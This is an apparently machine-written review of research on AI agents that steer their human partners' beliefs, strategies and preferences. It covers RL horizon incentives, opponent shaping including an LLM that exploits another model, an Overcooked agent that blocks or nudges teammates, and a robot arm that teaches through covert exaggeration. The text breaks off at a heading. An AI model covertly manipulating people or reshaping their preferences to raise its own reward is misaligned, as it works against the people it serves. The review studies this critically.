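# AI agents that shape how their human partners learn and what they come to prefer

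## How an agent comes to change the person it works with

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do many jobs alongside people. A robot carries one end of a table, a tutoring program picks the next exercise, a recommender queues the next video, and a chatbot drafts the next paragraph. Here, the AI system is called the agent, and the person it works with, teaches or serves is called the partner. The partner changes over repeated encounters. They may come to trust the agent, pick up its habits, forget how to do the task alone, or end up wanting different things.

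Here, influence means any change, intended or not, that the agent's behaviour causes in its partner. Steering is influence that the agent produces because it raises the agent's reward, the score its designers gave it to maximize. Almost everything a good tutor does is steering. Other steering looks more like manipulation, though accounts differ on what makes influence manipulative.

### Beliefs, skill, strategy and preferences

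An agent can change its partner's beliefs, skill, strategy and preferences. Beliefs are what the partner takes to be true about the world, the task or the agent. Skill is what the partner can do, and the simplest way to measure it is unassisted performance, or how well they do once the agent is gone. Strategy is the plan or habit they currently follow. Preferences are what they value.

An agent can produce the same change in behaviour in different ways. For example, four commuters might all switch from an old road to a new one after they start using a navigation app. The first thinks the old road is congested because the app reported that it was. The second can no longer find the way without directions. The third still prefers the old road but is tired of overriding the app's suggestions. The fourth has come to like the new road. Each case calls for a different response. Accurate information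 corrects the first commuter's belief, practice restores the second's skill, and the third returns to the old road once the app stops repeating its suggestions. The fourth may not want a remedy, which leaves open whether the earlier or the later preference should count.

Robotics research often represents several of these changes with one variable. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025) describes a family of models in which a hidden variable, $z$, governs how the person acts. It can stand for their willingness to adapt, their strategy or their preferences, and it updates in response to what the robot does. In one example, an autonomous car merges into the lane of an aggressive driver, who becomes wary and drives more defensively from then on, to the car's advantage. The driver may have learned a fact about this car, adopted a tactic, or become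 a more cautious person. The difference matters more to the driver than to the planning software, which works as long as $z$ predicts the driver's next move well.

### Policy, reward and horizon

Many of these agents learn their behaviour through reinforcement learning (RL), which is training by trial and error or from recorded trials. At each step the agent observes the state of its surroundings and acts. The surroundings then change, and the agent receives a number called the reward. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions based on what it observes. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) defines a policy as a probability distribution over actions, given the state. Training adjusts the policy to collect as much reward as possible over time.

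How much time is a design choice. The horizon is the number of future steps that count. Some tasks stop after a fixed number, and others run on indefinitely with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the quantity to maximize as

$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1}$$

where $R$ is the reward at each step. With $\gamma = 0$ only the next reward matters. With $\gamma = 0.9$ a reward ten steps further off still counts for about a third of its face value.

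In this set-up, everything outside the agent is part of its environment, people and objects alike, and training favours actions that move the environment into states that earn reward. When a human partner learns from experience, the agent's actions change how the partner responds later. If some of those responses earn more reward than others, the training objective contains an influence incentive, meaning that the agent can score higher by changing the partner.

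Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, describe a recommender that is scored on how well it predicts clicks. It can raise its score by predicting better or by changing its users so that they become easier to predict. They note that the same problem arises wherever the reward comes from human feedback, because an agent can satisfy people by changing their preferences to ones that are easier to satisfy. They also distinguish between whether an incentive exists and whether a given learner will find it. A learner that counts only its present reward has no reason to work on changing anyone, since the benefit arrives later.

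Setting $\gamma$ to zero is not always enough to keep a learner short-sighted. Krueger and colleagues added an outer loop that trained several learners in parallel and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. Each learner still aimed at its immediate score, but the outer loop chose which learners to copy based on results that earlier changes to the environment had improved. In a simulated news recommender, this made users' interests drift earlier, faster and further. They had designed the simulation so that interests could drift, so the experiment shows that a change in training method can bring out the incentive to change users, but it does not estimate how far real feeds move their readers.

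### Adapting to a partner and steering one

An invented example shows the effect of the horizon. An agent and a partner travel together over many rounds, and in each round both choose route A or route B. The agent earns 4 if both choose B, 6 if both choose A, and nothing if they choose differently. The partner starts out choosing B and switches permanently to A after two mismatches.

An agent that adapts takes B every time and earns $4n$ over $n$ rounds. An agent that steers takes A from the start, earns nothing for two rounds while the partner holds out, and then earns 6 a round, for a total of $6(n-2)$. Over five rounds, adapting earns 20 and steering earns 18. They tie at 24 over six rounds, and steering earns more over any longer run, such as 48 against 40 over ten rounds. If the rounds never end but the agent discounts later ones by a factor of $\gamma$ per round, steering is better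 when $6\gamma^2$ exceeds 4, or when $\gamma$ is above roughly 0.82. The reward and the partner are the same in every case, so whether the agent adapts to the partner or tries to change them depends only on its horizon.

This calculation leaves out the partner's own payoff and the chance that the partner won't switch. The result is the same whether route A is quicker for both or the partner was taking B to pass their mother's house. As for the chance of failure, suppose the partner switches with probability $p$ and otherwise never does, and the agent returns to B after two failed rounds. Trying to steer then benefits the agent on average only if $p$ is greater than $4/(n-2)$, which for ten rounds means better than even odds.

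Researchers who study human-robot teams call this willingness to change adaptability. In *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017), a person and a robot carry a table that they can turn clockwise or counter-clockwise. When they choose different directions, the person may switch to the robot's direction at the next step. Adaptability measures how likely that switch is, from 0 for someone who always insists on their own direction to 1 for someone who almost surely yields. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) shows a robot using a model of the user's adaptability. The robot gave way to a user who kept pushing the joystick left, to keep that user's trust, but led a user it had inferred to be adaptable towards the goal that scored better.

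Building robots that influence people can be justified when the robot has information the person lacks, since always following the person would waste it. But a robot can learn to influence people just as well without such information. In the running example of *Learning Latent Representations to Co-Adapt to Humans* (2022), a robot and a person build towers together, and the robot does best when both reach for the block closest to the robot. If the person tends to pick whichever block the robot took last time, training encourages a policy that leads the person to the block that is convenient for the robot.

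In *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction*, Xie, Losey and colleagues (2020) came closest to a controlled test of how the horizon over which an agent maximizes reward matters. They trained two versions of the same kind of agent, one to maximize reward in the current interaction and the other to maximize discounted reward across many interactions. Neither version could see the other player's latent strategy (its current plan), so both had to predict it from the previous interaction.

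In one simulation, the agent chased an invisible target around a circle. The target moved one step clockwise if the agent had finished the previous interaction inside the circle, and one step counterclockwise if it had finished outside. The short-horizon agent learned to reach the target accurately every time. With no added reward for influence, the long-horizon agent learned to overshoot and undershoot so that the target moved back and forth near the agent's starting point, and it earned more reward than the short-horizon agent.

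Xie and colleagues then had two robot arms play air hockey. The striker always aimed away from the spot where the blocker had last made a block, and the blocker got a bonus for blocks on the left. Against the short-horizon blocker, shots spread evenly over left, middle and right. The long-horizon blocker drew 41% of shots to the left, when the striker's rule allowed at most about half, and earned an average reward of 1.15, compared with 1.0 for the short-horizon blocker. A long horizon leads an agent to steer its partner only when the agent can gain by it. In other simulations, where every strategy of the other player suited the agent equally well, the short-horizon and long-horizon versions did equally well.

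There is less evidence from play against humans. Xie and colleagues had planned to test the steering version on people but found it too brittle, because it had learned to block with the edge of its paddle and failed when humans shot imperfectly. They instead tested the version that only adapts, against a single expert. It stopped 29 of 40 shots, compared with 18 of 40 for a standard RL agent. The experiment therefore shows an agent steering only a machine that follows a fixed rule, and adapting to only one person.

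### From cars to language models

An early version of this idea came from research on self-driving cars. *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) describes a car that takes account of how other drivers will react to its actions. Earlier designs had usually treated those drivers as moving obstacles to predict and avoid. The paper models a driver as pursuing their own reward function, estimated from recorded driving, and the car chooses the action that works best for it given the driver's likely response. Sadigh's later overview, *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, describes this as a game between a leader and a follower.

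The car merged in front of people to slow them down, blocked two lanes to push them into a third, and backed up slightly at an intersection so that the other driver would go first. These manoeuvres came out of the optimization; no one had programmed them as signals. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018) added probing, where the car inches forward to find out what sort of driver it faces. User studies supported both versions. But the planning model estimates the driver's reward function without representing how encounters with the car might change it. It therefore covers the car's effect on what the driver does at the intersection, but not lasting changes in the driver's habits.

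Lasting change entered from game theory, under the name opponent shaping. Ordinary learning programs treat the other players as a static part of the environment, even when those players are learning too. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, gave an agent a rule, LOLA for short, that looks one step ahead at what the other learner is about to learn:

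$$V^1(\theta^1, \theta^2 + \Delta\theta^2) \approx V^1(\theta^1, \theta^2) + (\Delta\theta^2)^T \nabla_{\theta^2} V^1(\theta^1, \theta^2)$$

Here $\theta^1$ and $\theta^2$ are the numbers that fix the two players' policies, $V^1$ is the total reward the first player expects, and $\Delta\theta^2$ is the second player's next update. The last term measures how much that update will help or hurt the first player. Since the update depends partly on how the first player behaves now, the first player can adjust its behaviour to bring about an update that is better for it.

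Foerster and colleagues tried this on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better in any single round by defecting, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. Two ordinary learners ended up defecting and scored about −2 a round. Two LOLA agents averaged −1.06, close to the −1 of full cooperation. They mostly played tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the other's last move. When a LOLA agent played an ordinary learner, the LOLA agent scored −1.28 and the learner it shaped scored −1.54, which was still better than the learner would have done against another ordinary learner.

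LOLA in its basic form needs the other player's parameters, which no person can supply. Cooperation weakened when the agents had to infer them from behaviour. In a coin-collecting game, the share of collected coins that matched the agent's own colour fell from around 80% to around 60%. LOLA also assumes that the other side does no shaping. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting conduct "arrogant", because each agent expects to influence the other without having to respond to the other's influence. This assumption suits people poorly, since they soon work out how to get what they want from a machine.

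Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) applied the technique to language models in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*. They had two copies of a small model, the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2, play repeated two-player games. One copy was updated after every 20-round episode. The other, the shaper, was updated once every five episodes, based on its total reward across them, and was given a running tally of past moves. Each of the shaper's updates therefore covered several of its opponent's updates, and the shaper did not need access to the opponent's parameters.

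In the prisoner's dilemma, two ordinary learners earned 1 each per round, while the shaper ended with 3.96 and its opponent with 0.10. The shaper had first cooperated enough to keep the other model cooperating, then gradually stopped. In the stag hunt, a game in which both players do best if they coordinate on the riskier choice, ordinary pairs averaged 1.30 each, and with a shaper present both players got 3.96. The same method produced near-total exploitation in one game and a shared gain in the other because the games rewarded different things. Giving an ordinary learner a similar tally did not reproduce the effect. Garcia Segura and colleagues tested one small model, restricted to single-word moves in games with two options, so their results provide little evidence about what a fluent model could do to a person in conversation.

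Research on people and machines that adapt to each other began before the shaping literature, but most of it is recent. For *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation*, Kumar, Chen and Wang (2024) searched for studies published before January 2024 and tabulated 77. In the earliest, from 2002, a person and a software agent played a game of guessing each other's state of mind. About one paper a year followed until 2017, and 50 of the 77 appeared in the last five years covered by the search. They counted 69 studies that dealt with adaptation in both directions and 21 that used reinforcement learning, the most common method.

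Most of this work took place in laboratories with few people. Fifteen of the studies had fewer than ten participants and another 23 reported none. The studies also measured the team's output more often than learning. Twenty-four reported effectiveness and 15 reported efficiency, while two reported learning rates. Focusing mostly on task performance can miss how the human partner changed.

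## A cooking-game partner that steers its human teammate

Xie and colleagues built an agent that steered its opponent, but they never tested it on people. *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Dragan and Levine, 2023) tested steering on human partners in a game where both players shared one score. The agent learned entirely from recordings of people playing with each other, so it needed no simulator and no practice games with humans, which are expensive and, in some settings, unsafe.

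### Overcooked and its changed scoring

Overcooked is a video game that researchers have simplified into a common test of teamwork between people and machines. Two cooks move around a small kitchen laid out as a grid. They put three onions or tomatoes in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, plate it and deliver it, which earns the team 20 points. At each step, a player can stand still, move in one of four directions, or interact with whatever is in front of them. Players can't send messages, so they influence each other through where they stand and what they leave around the kitchen.

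People soon find good strategies for the ordinary game, which leaves an agent little to improve. Hong and colleagues therefore changed the scoring to give the agent information its partner lacked. In one version, Human Deliver, a soup was worth double if the human served it. In another, Tomato Bonus, a soup with only tomatoes was worth double.

For the first experiment, the researchers recorded 20 ordinary games between pairs of people, each 1,200 steps long. They recorded five more in which one player earned a small reward for moving ingredients onto counters and the other player didn't know about the reward. This side task made the play messier, because the uninformed player could not predict what their teammate would do. The researchers wanted messier play because an agent learns little about how people respond to odd behaviour if nobody in its data behaves oddly. They could then relabel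 the recordings with whichever scoring they wanted the agent to maximize.

### Building a tactic from fragments

Offline reinforcement learning (RL) trains an agent only on recorded play. The agent can't try an action to see what happens, so it uses the recordings to estimate each action's Q-value, which is the total discounted reward it expects if it takes that action in a given situation and then follows its policy. Training moves each Q-value towards the reward that followed the action plus the discounted value of the next situation. The reward for delivering a soup therefore raises the value of the step before it, and then of earlier steps.

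Value can also spread from one recording to another. Suppose that in one game a player picks up a plate by mistake and puts it down near their teammate, and nothing comes of it. In another game, a player notices a nearby plate, picks it up and serves a soup. From the second game, the program learns to assign a high value to having a plate near the partner. It then assigns value to putting the plate there in the first game too, even though that earned nothing at the time. Hong and colleagues call this stitching. It works only if the program treats the two moments as similar. Their program described each moment with 64 hand-chosen features, such as the agent's position relative to the other player, the closest plate and the pot.

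A rough calculation shows how strongly Human Deliver rewards handing over the plate. The agent's discount factor was 0.99 per step. Suppose, with invented timings, that the agent would take 10 steps to serve a soup itself, and a partner who found a plate beside them would take 30. Serving it alone is worth $20 \times 0.99^{10}$, or about 18 points, and leaving the plate is worth $40 \times 0.99^{30}$, or about 30. Even if the agent earned nothing when the partner ignored the plate, leaving it would earn more on average as long as the partner used it to serve the soup more than about 61% of the time.

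When an agent learns only from recordings, its Q-value for an action nobody took in a given situation is a guess, and a policy that always picks the highest value will favour guesses that are too high. An agent that could practise would try the action, fail and correct the estimate. Hong and colleagues instead used conservative Q-learning (CQL), which lowers Q-values across all actions during training and raises them again for the actions people took. This discourages actions that have no support in the recordings. The agent can still arrive at a new tactic by combining familiar actions in a new sequence.

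The researchers compared this agent with two that imitate recorded players. One used behaviour cloning, which trains a program to copy the recorded play, and the other copied only the ten highest-scoring games. Neither can combine a mistake from one game with a success from another.

### Leaving a plate beside the partner

Hong and colleagues illustrate the first tactic with a game in which the human is carrying an onion while a soup waits on the stove. The agent puts a plate on the counter near the human and leaves to fetch ingredients for the next soup. The human drops the onion, takes the plate and fills it, and is then well placed to deliver the soup. Hong and colleagues checked the recordings and found no one using this tactic, although the recordings did include its component actions, such as players putting down plates they had picked up by mistake.

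The human teammate doesn't have to learn anything for the agent to steer them. Hong and colleagues describe the agent as influencing someone whose policy stays fixed, by putting them in a situation where their existing habits lead them to act differently. This changes the teammate's next action, but their strategy, skill and preferences can stay the same.

Ten people evaluated the agents, playing 30 games of 400 steps for each layout and method. The offline RL agent outscored both imitators on the ordinary and changed tasks. According to Science News Explores' *AI learned how to influence humans by watching a video game*, the RL agent's teams averaged 220 points in Human Deliver, about 50% more than the next best method, and 165 in Tomato Bonus, about double what other teams scored. The results depend on the habits of just ten people, who each played about three games per layout and method.

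### Blocking the onions

The second experiment used two kitchens where players can get in each other's way, and tomato-only soups again counted double. Hong and colleagues recorded 20 new games of 1,200 steps in each kitchen. One player knew about the bonus, and the other knew only that they were missing some information. This encouraged the informed players to try different ways of influencing their teammates, and the teammates to respond. The experiment therefore tests whether the agent can time its influence to what the partner is doing, not whether it can invent a tactic that nobody demonstrated.

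Timing matters because blocking someone's path to the onions costs the agent time it could spend cooking, so it pays only while the partner is heading there. The agent has to infer the partner's latent strategy, $z$, from their recent behaviour, $h$. A network called an encoder, $f$, does this, and it trains together with a decoder, $d$, to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log d(s' \mid s, a, z)\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(f(z \mid h)\,\|\,p_0(z)\right)\right]$$

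The first term rewards a $z$ that helps predict the next state of the kitchen, $s'$, from the current state $s$ and the agent's action $a$. The second penalizes a $z$ that is far from $p_0$, the estimate from the step before, so that the agent doesn't revise its view of the partner after every small movement. Nobody has to label the recordings with what the players were planning. In practice, Hong and colleagues simplified the decoder to predict only the partner's action. The encoder read the last four states and summarized them in eight numbers, which the agent used as an extra input when choosing its actions.

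In the paper's example, the partner heads for the onions, and the agent blocks the way and stays there. Once the partner appears to be going for the tomatoes, the agent stops blocking and returns to its own task.

Hong and colleagues compared this agent with behaviour cloning, with offline RL that saw only the current state, and with a version of Xie and colleagues' method they adapted to recorded data. They also tested an agent that received the same history but was not separately trained to predict the partner. Both of their own history-based agents scored far above behaviour cloning and plain offline RL, and the one with the encoder did best. Science News' *Overcooked & Outplayed*, a teaching guide to the study, puts its lead over the agent that ignored the partner's strategy at about 50%.

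Hong and colleagues present this as influence on the human's policy itself, a stronger claim than they make for the plate. But four steps of history show where someone is walking more clearly than what they are planning. A person who turns to the tomatoes may have worked out that tomatoes are worth more, or may just be going around an obstacle and would go back to onions once the path was clear. Counting what people pick up when nothing is blocking them would help tell the two apart.

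### Influence or better cooking

An agent can raise the team's score by influencing its partner or by cooking faster, so a higher score with human partners doesn't prove influence. The key control is to pair the agent with a scripted partner, a program it cannot influence. An agent that is only better at its own share of the work should keep its lead over other agents, while one that depends on influence should lose some of it. However, the script may behave unlike anyone in the recordings, and an agent can do badly with an unfamiliar partner even if its success with humans didn't depend on influence.

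Another possible sign of influence is that a team earns more in the last 100 steps of a game than in the first 100, which may mean the partner is moving towards the better strategy. But reward would also rise without any steering. Points arrive only on delivery, and a game starts with no soup ready, so some of the first 100 steps can't earn anything. People also get used to the controls and to their teammate. A rise is better evidence of influence if it is larger than the rise with agents that don't steer. Even then, a single game can't show whether the partner would still choose tomatoes with someone else the next day, or whether the tactic would keep working on a person who had faced it many times.

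How to interpret the results also depends on what the evaluators knew. Hong and colleagues describe the changed tasks as ones where the human has less information, but they do not report what they told the ten evaluators about the scoring. Science News Explores and the Science News guide both state that the players were not told about the double points. Neither makes clear whether the evaluators knew that something was missing, as the uninformed players in the second set of recordings did. Someone who knows there is a hidden rule may treat a plate on the counter as a hint and try to work out what it means, instead of just reacting to it as someone unaware of the rule would.

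### When the objective is wrong

Hong and colleagues call influence a "double-edged sword". An agent that knows more than its partner can act as a coach, but one that is wrong about the world or about what people value will steer its partner towards worse results. They cite recommender systems, which have wasted people's time and contributed to polarization by influencing them in pursuit of the wrong objective. As a next step, they propose giving agents a proper measure of their own uncertainty.

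Because the reward labels are separate from the recorded games, a designer could relabel the same games to favour onions, and training would then reward steering people away from tomatoes. The algorithm does not check whether the human partner would endorse the goal. Micah Carroll, a computer scientist at Berkeley who did not take part in the study, told Science News Explores that blocking may be acceptable in a game but could be dangerous if an AI blocked people's access to places or information. Carroll added that people still lack good ways to tell an AI which kinds of influence they accept.

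### What newer studies measure

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, count more than 700 papers that use the cooking game Overcooked to study zero-shot coordination, or cooperating with a partner the agent has never met. Most of this research tries to make agents adapt to people. In the standard user study, each person plays with several agents for a few minutes each, and researchers compare the team scores and the players' opinions of the agents. Zhang and colleagues had 73 people play 200 steps with each of six agents and rate each agent from 1 to 5 on qualities such as how well it adapted and how frustrating it was.

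In *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), participants played three four-minute games and answered surveys on workload, trust, fluency and satisfaction. Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo (2026), in *Adaptive Human–AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement*, had 24 people complete two sessions of about 20 minutes, one with their agent and one with a comparison agent, and reported only the joint reward. In the Cramped Room kitchen, for example, teams averaged 118 with their agent and 80 with the comparison agent. Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2026), in *CooT*, report that people preferred their agent as a partner and found it more adaptive and reliable.

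These designs treat human learning as a nuisance. In *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025), 40 people played with a different agent in each of six rounds, in random order to minimize trends from the order of play. Ahmad and colleagues randomized the order of their two sessions for the same reason. Randomizing the order is sensible when the aim is to find the best agent, but it averages out the changes in the human partners that would show whether an agent had influenced them for longer than a game.

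One of the newer studies sets out to steer. Sheng and Paleja (2026), in *Beyond Partner Diversity*, first trained a pool of simulated teams, with a bonus for actions that made a teammate's useful follow-up more likely. They then trained a predictor to judge which of those teams the current game most resembles. If $p_t(m)$ is the predicted resemblance to team $m$ at step $t$, and $S(m)$ is that team's score on a scale from 0 to 1, the quality of the current play is

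$$\sum_m p_t(m)\,S(m)$$

During training, the agent earned extra reward whenever this quality rose over the next few steps, so it learned to steer the whole team towards patterns that had scored well before.

Sheng and Paleja tested the agent with 30 people, ten who played alone with it and 20 who played in pairs with it as a third teammate. In a kitchen that requires a long chain of handovers, single players averaged 251.4 points with the steering agent, against 217.0 and 173.7 with two agents trained only to work with diverse partners. Pairs also scored significantly higher with the steering agent in one kitchen. Sheng and Paleja report no significant gain in the other four combinations of kitchen and team size. People still trusted machine teammates less than human ones. The study measured scores and opinions, so it doesn't show whether anyone kept using the better patterns in games without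 the agent.

Team scores can also hide who adapted to whom. In *Who is Helping Whom?*, Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025) point out that a team can score well even when the person is making up for an idle or inflexible agent. They count constructive interdependencies, cases where one player's action lets the other do something that contributes to a finished soup. An onion that one player leaves on the counter counts if the other takes it and cooks it, but not if the two just pass it back and forth. When they paired leading agents with people, they found few such interdependencies, and teams with higher scores did not reliably have more of them. The plate beside the partner would count under this measure, but blocking the onions would not, since it hands over nothing that the partner then uses.

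*CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), which introduces software for running such experiments, comes closest to measuring a change in the human. Over successive games with an AI partner, people took on more of the deliveries and left more of the onion work to the agent, while the team's score stayed flat. The shift happened within a session, though, and people may have moved to deliveries because the agent was already handling the onions. None of these studies reports a later test without the agent. Such a test could compare how people who had played with a steering agent and people who had played with an ordinary one act in the same kitchen with a new partner.

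## A robot arm that teaches its operator and can also change the operator's goal

Hong and colleagues' cooking agent predicted where its teammate was heading but did not estimate what the teammate understood. In *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning* (2023), Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues gave a robot arm an estimate of what its operator believes about the arm and a way to predict how each new observation would change that belief. The robot could then choose movements that corrected the belief sooner. When the researchers applied the same method to what an operator wants, the robot changed a simulated operator's goal.

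### The operator's understanding as a changing state

Anyone who steers an unfamiliar robot arm has an internal model of it, a working idea of how it will respond. A beginner may expect the arm to follow their hand at once and find that it lags behind. Tian and colleagues write the internal model as a short list of numbers, $\theta_H$, and treat learning as a change in those numbers over time:

$$\theta_H^{t+1} = f_L\left(\theta_H^0,\; x^{0:t+1},\; u_H^{0:t}\right)$$

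Here $\theta_H^0$ is the operator's first guess, $x^{0:t+1}$ is everything the arm has done up to the next moment, and $u_H^{0:t}$ is every command the operator has given. The function $f_L$ turns this history into an updated internal model. Because the robot's movements are part of $x$, they affect what the operator learns.

Cognitive scientists have proposed several forms for $f_L$. People might weigh evidence by the rules of probability, for example, or adjust their guess step by step to reduce its error. Tian and colleagues approximated $f_L$ from data instead of choosing one of these theories. They trained a transformer, the type of neural network used in language models, on recordings of novices learning on their own.

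The recordings contain the arm's positions and the novices' commands, but not their beliefs. The method infers beliefs by assuming that people act almost optimally given their current internal model:

$$P(u_H \mid x; \theta_H) \propto e^{Q_H(x, u_H; \theta_H)}$$

$Q_H$ is the total reward the operator would expect from a command if their internal model were correct. As an invented example, suppose an arm drifts 2 cm to the left on every move and the operator wants it to go 10 cm to the right. Someone who commands 10 cm probably hasn't noticed the drift, and someone who commands 12 cm probably has. A command of 11 cm suggests that they have learned to correct for only part of it. Training adjusts the network until the beliefs it predicts make the recorded commands as likely as possible.

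But the person who commanded 11 cm may know about the drift and just be cautious. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that the network will misclassify a consistent bias, such as planning only a moment ahead, as a belief, and that the robot may then influence people in unintended ways. They also assume that people always act on their current best guess, which excludes beginners who try a movement just to see what happens.

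Every change in the internal model also changes the best way to act, and computing that would normally take a new round of RL for every moment of every recording. Tian and colleagues avoid this with a standard simplification from control engineering, called linear-quadratic. "Linear" means that the arm's next position is a weighted sum of its current position and the command, so doubling a command doubles its effect. "Quadratic" means that the operator's penalty grows with the square of the distance from the goal and the square of the effort. Under these assumptions, a known formula gives the best command for any internal model, and the network can train on it directly. However, the internal model has to be simple. For the arm, it consisted of four numbers describing how strongly the arm responds and how far it drifts.

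### Rewarding the robot for teaching

The robot plans by RL, with the operator's internal model included in the state of its surroundings. At each step the arm carries out the average of the operator's command and the robot's own, and the robot receives the reward

$$r_R = -\lVert \theta_H - \theta^* \rVert^2 - \lVert u - u_H \rVert^2$$

The first term penalizes the gap between the operator's internal model and the arm's true behaviour, $\theta^*$. The second penalizes the gap between the command the arm carries out, $u$, and the operator's command, $u_H$, which discourages the robot from interfering.

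A hypothetical example shows why this reward favours strong intervention early and none later. Suppose the operator's estimate is off by 2 and would stay that way for ten steps. Leaving the operator alone brings a penalty of 4 a step, or 40 in total. Departing from the operator's command by 3 on the first step adds 9, and if that corrects the estimate from the second step onwards, the total is 13. If the estimate is off by only 0.5, the total penalty is 2.5 without intervention and 9.25 with the same intervention, so the robot does better by not intervening.

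Tian and colleagues first tested this on simulated learners that controlled either a lunar lander or a robot arm. One type of learner updated its model after every surprise, and the other ignored small surprises. The teaching robot corrected their models much faster than practice alone or random pushes, and about as fast as a robot that had the true learning rule. In three of the four combinations of task and learner, it stopped intervening once the learner's model was accurate enough. The exception was the robot arm with the learner that ignored small surprises, because gentle corrections had no effect on that learner.

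### Testing the method on ten people

In the user study, participants pointed an index finger at a webcam to guide a real arm with seven joints to four targets on a table, in a diamond pattern. Software made the arm drift along one of two axes, in effect creating two unfamiliar robots. Twelve people practised without help to provide the recordings. Ten others took part in the test, each using one drifting arm with teaching and the other without, in varying order, for three runs of about a minute each. Before each set of runs, they used the arm without drift to reset their expectations.

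Since nobody can observe an internal model directly, Tian and colleagues measured how far each command was from the best command for the arm's true behaviour. People's commands were significantly closer to the best ones with teaching than without it (F(1,19) = 12.943, p = 0.001). The robot taught by first exaggerating the drift, which made the problem easier to notice, and later following the operator's commands more closely.

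Exaggeration works only if the operator mistakes the robot's push for the arm's natural behaviour. The method assumes this mistake by modelling a person who believes the robot is adding nothing. An operator who knew about the push could discount it and would learn much less. The robot therefore uses misleading evidence to teach a true belief, which would fail any test of legitimacy that rules out covert influence.

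In a survey, participants did not report performing better with the teaching robot (p = 0.689) or understanding the arm better (p = 0.299). Tian and colleagues suggest that the sessions were too short for people to feel the difference. People may also have been reacting to the robot's pushes without understanding the arm any better. The robot could keep adding its own input throughout the teaching runs, and nobody tested participants afterward on the same drifting arm without that input. If understanding had built up, the advantage should have grown between the first and second halves of the session, but the evidence that it changed at all was weak (p = 0.098). The study's only comparison was with no teaching, so it can't show whether the learned model worked better than telling people that the arm drifts.

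### Later robot teachers

Several newer studies test what people can do after the help ends. In *Shared Autonomy for Proximal Teaching*, Srivastava, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2025) chose which skill a student should practise without modelling how people learn. They had novices drive a simulated racetrack with and without assistance, and picked the skill that improved most with assistance. When the assistance was strong, this choice matched a professional coach's more than 90% of the time. During practice, the car handled everything except the control the student needed to work on. In later laps without help, these students cut their times by an average of 29 seconds, compared with 11 seconds for students who had practised alone. One student noticed no improvement while practising but was sure afterwards that their steering had improved. As in Tian and colleagues' survey, how people felt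 during the lesson was a poor guide to whether it worked.

Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Proximal State Nudging*, call linear-quadratic models of a student a strong assumption. They instead estimate how much a student could learn in each situation, $s$, from the difference that help makes there:

$$\phi(s) = \mathbb{E}[R \mid s, \text{with help}] - \mathbb{E}[R \mid s, \text{alone}]$$

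where $R$ is the reward for the task. The car guides the student towards situations where this difference is large. A large difference shows that help improves performance, but not that practice there would teach the student anything, so the unassisted test matters. Sixty people took part, half in racing and half in parallel parking. In racing, students' unassisted lap times improved about five times as much as with ordinary shared control. Students who practised entirely alone improved their lap times even more, but had more than twice as many collisions while practising. In parking, the clearest gains came when students started from an angle they hadn't practised.

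In *Skill-informed Data-driven Haptic Nudges for High-dimensional Human Motor Learning*, Kamboj, Ranganathan and colleagues (2026) learned a model of the learner from data. They separated skill from performance because a person can hit a target using a clumsy habit that holds them back later. Participants wore a hand exoskeleton and moved a cursor by coordinating their finger joints. A vibration on a fingertip suggested moving that finger more. The system used the model, which had seven hidden levels of skill and was fitted to recordings of only five people, to choose which finger to nudge.

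The test had three groups of ten people. Those who received these nudges ended their movements closer to the target than those who received no nudges or nudges chosen by a simpler rule, but the differences were significant only at the lenient 0.10 level. Most other differences between the groups were not significant. The vibrations were too weak to move anyone's fingers, so participants could tell the hint apart from their own movement. The operators in Tian and colleagues' study could not easily do this.

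Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning*, instead reward their drone-racing coach for improving how well the learner would fly without its help. Some language-model tutors similarly aim to improve what students can do alone. The coach can therefore let a learner make a mistake that is likely to teach them something. Testing the learner alone at every step of training would be impractical, so the coach trained on simulated learners whose skill changed according to rules the researchers wrote. Under these rules, novices gain most from small successes, and skilled learners gain more from failure than novices do.

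Wang and colleagues tested the coach on 33 people in three groups of 11. After 15 practice laps, the group trained by the new coach flew 27.9% faster than before. The groups trained by two comparison coaches improved by 11.3% and 6.2%, gains that could have been due to chance. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant (p between 0.09 and 0.16). Software controlled thrust and pitch for everyone, so the learners practised only two of a drone's four controls.

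Other robot teachers rely less on guessing what a person has understood. *CANINE* (2026) describes a robot guide dog that infers why its handler made a mistake and gives spoken corrections. Blindfolded sighted participants learned faster with these corrections than with generic instructions, and a follow-up found that the improvement lasted two weeks. The method in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) keeps a set of guesses about what a learner thinks the robot is trying to achieve, and rules some out after each demonstration. It also tests what the learner has understood, rather than assuming they learned everything the demonstration should have taught them.

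### Changing a goal to save effort

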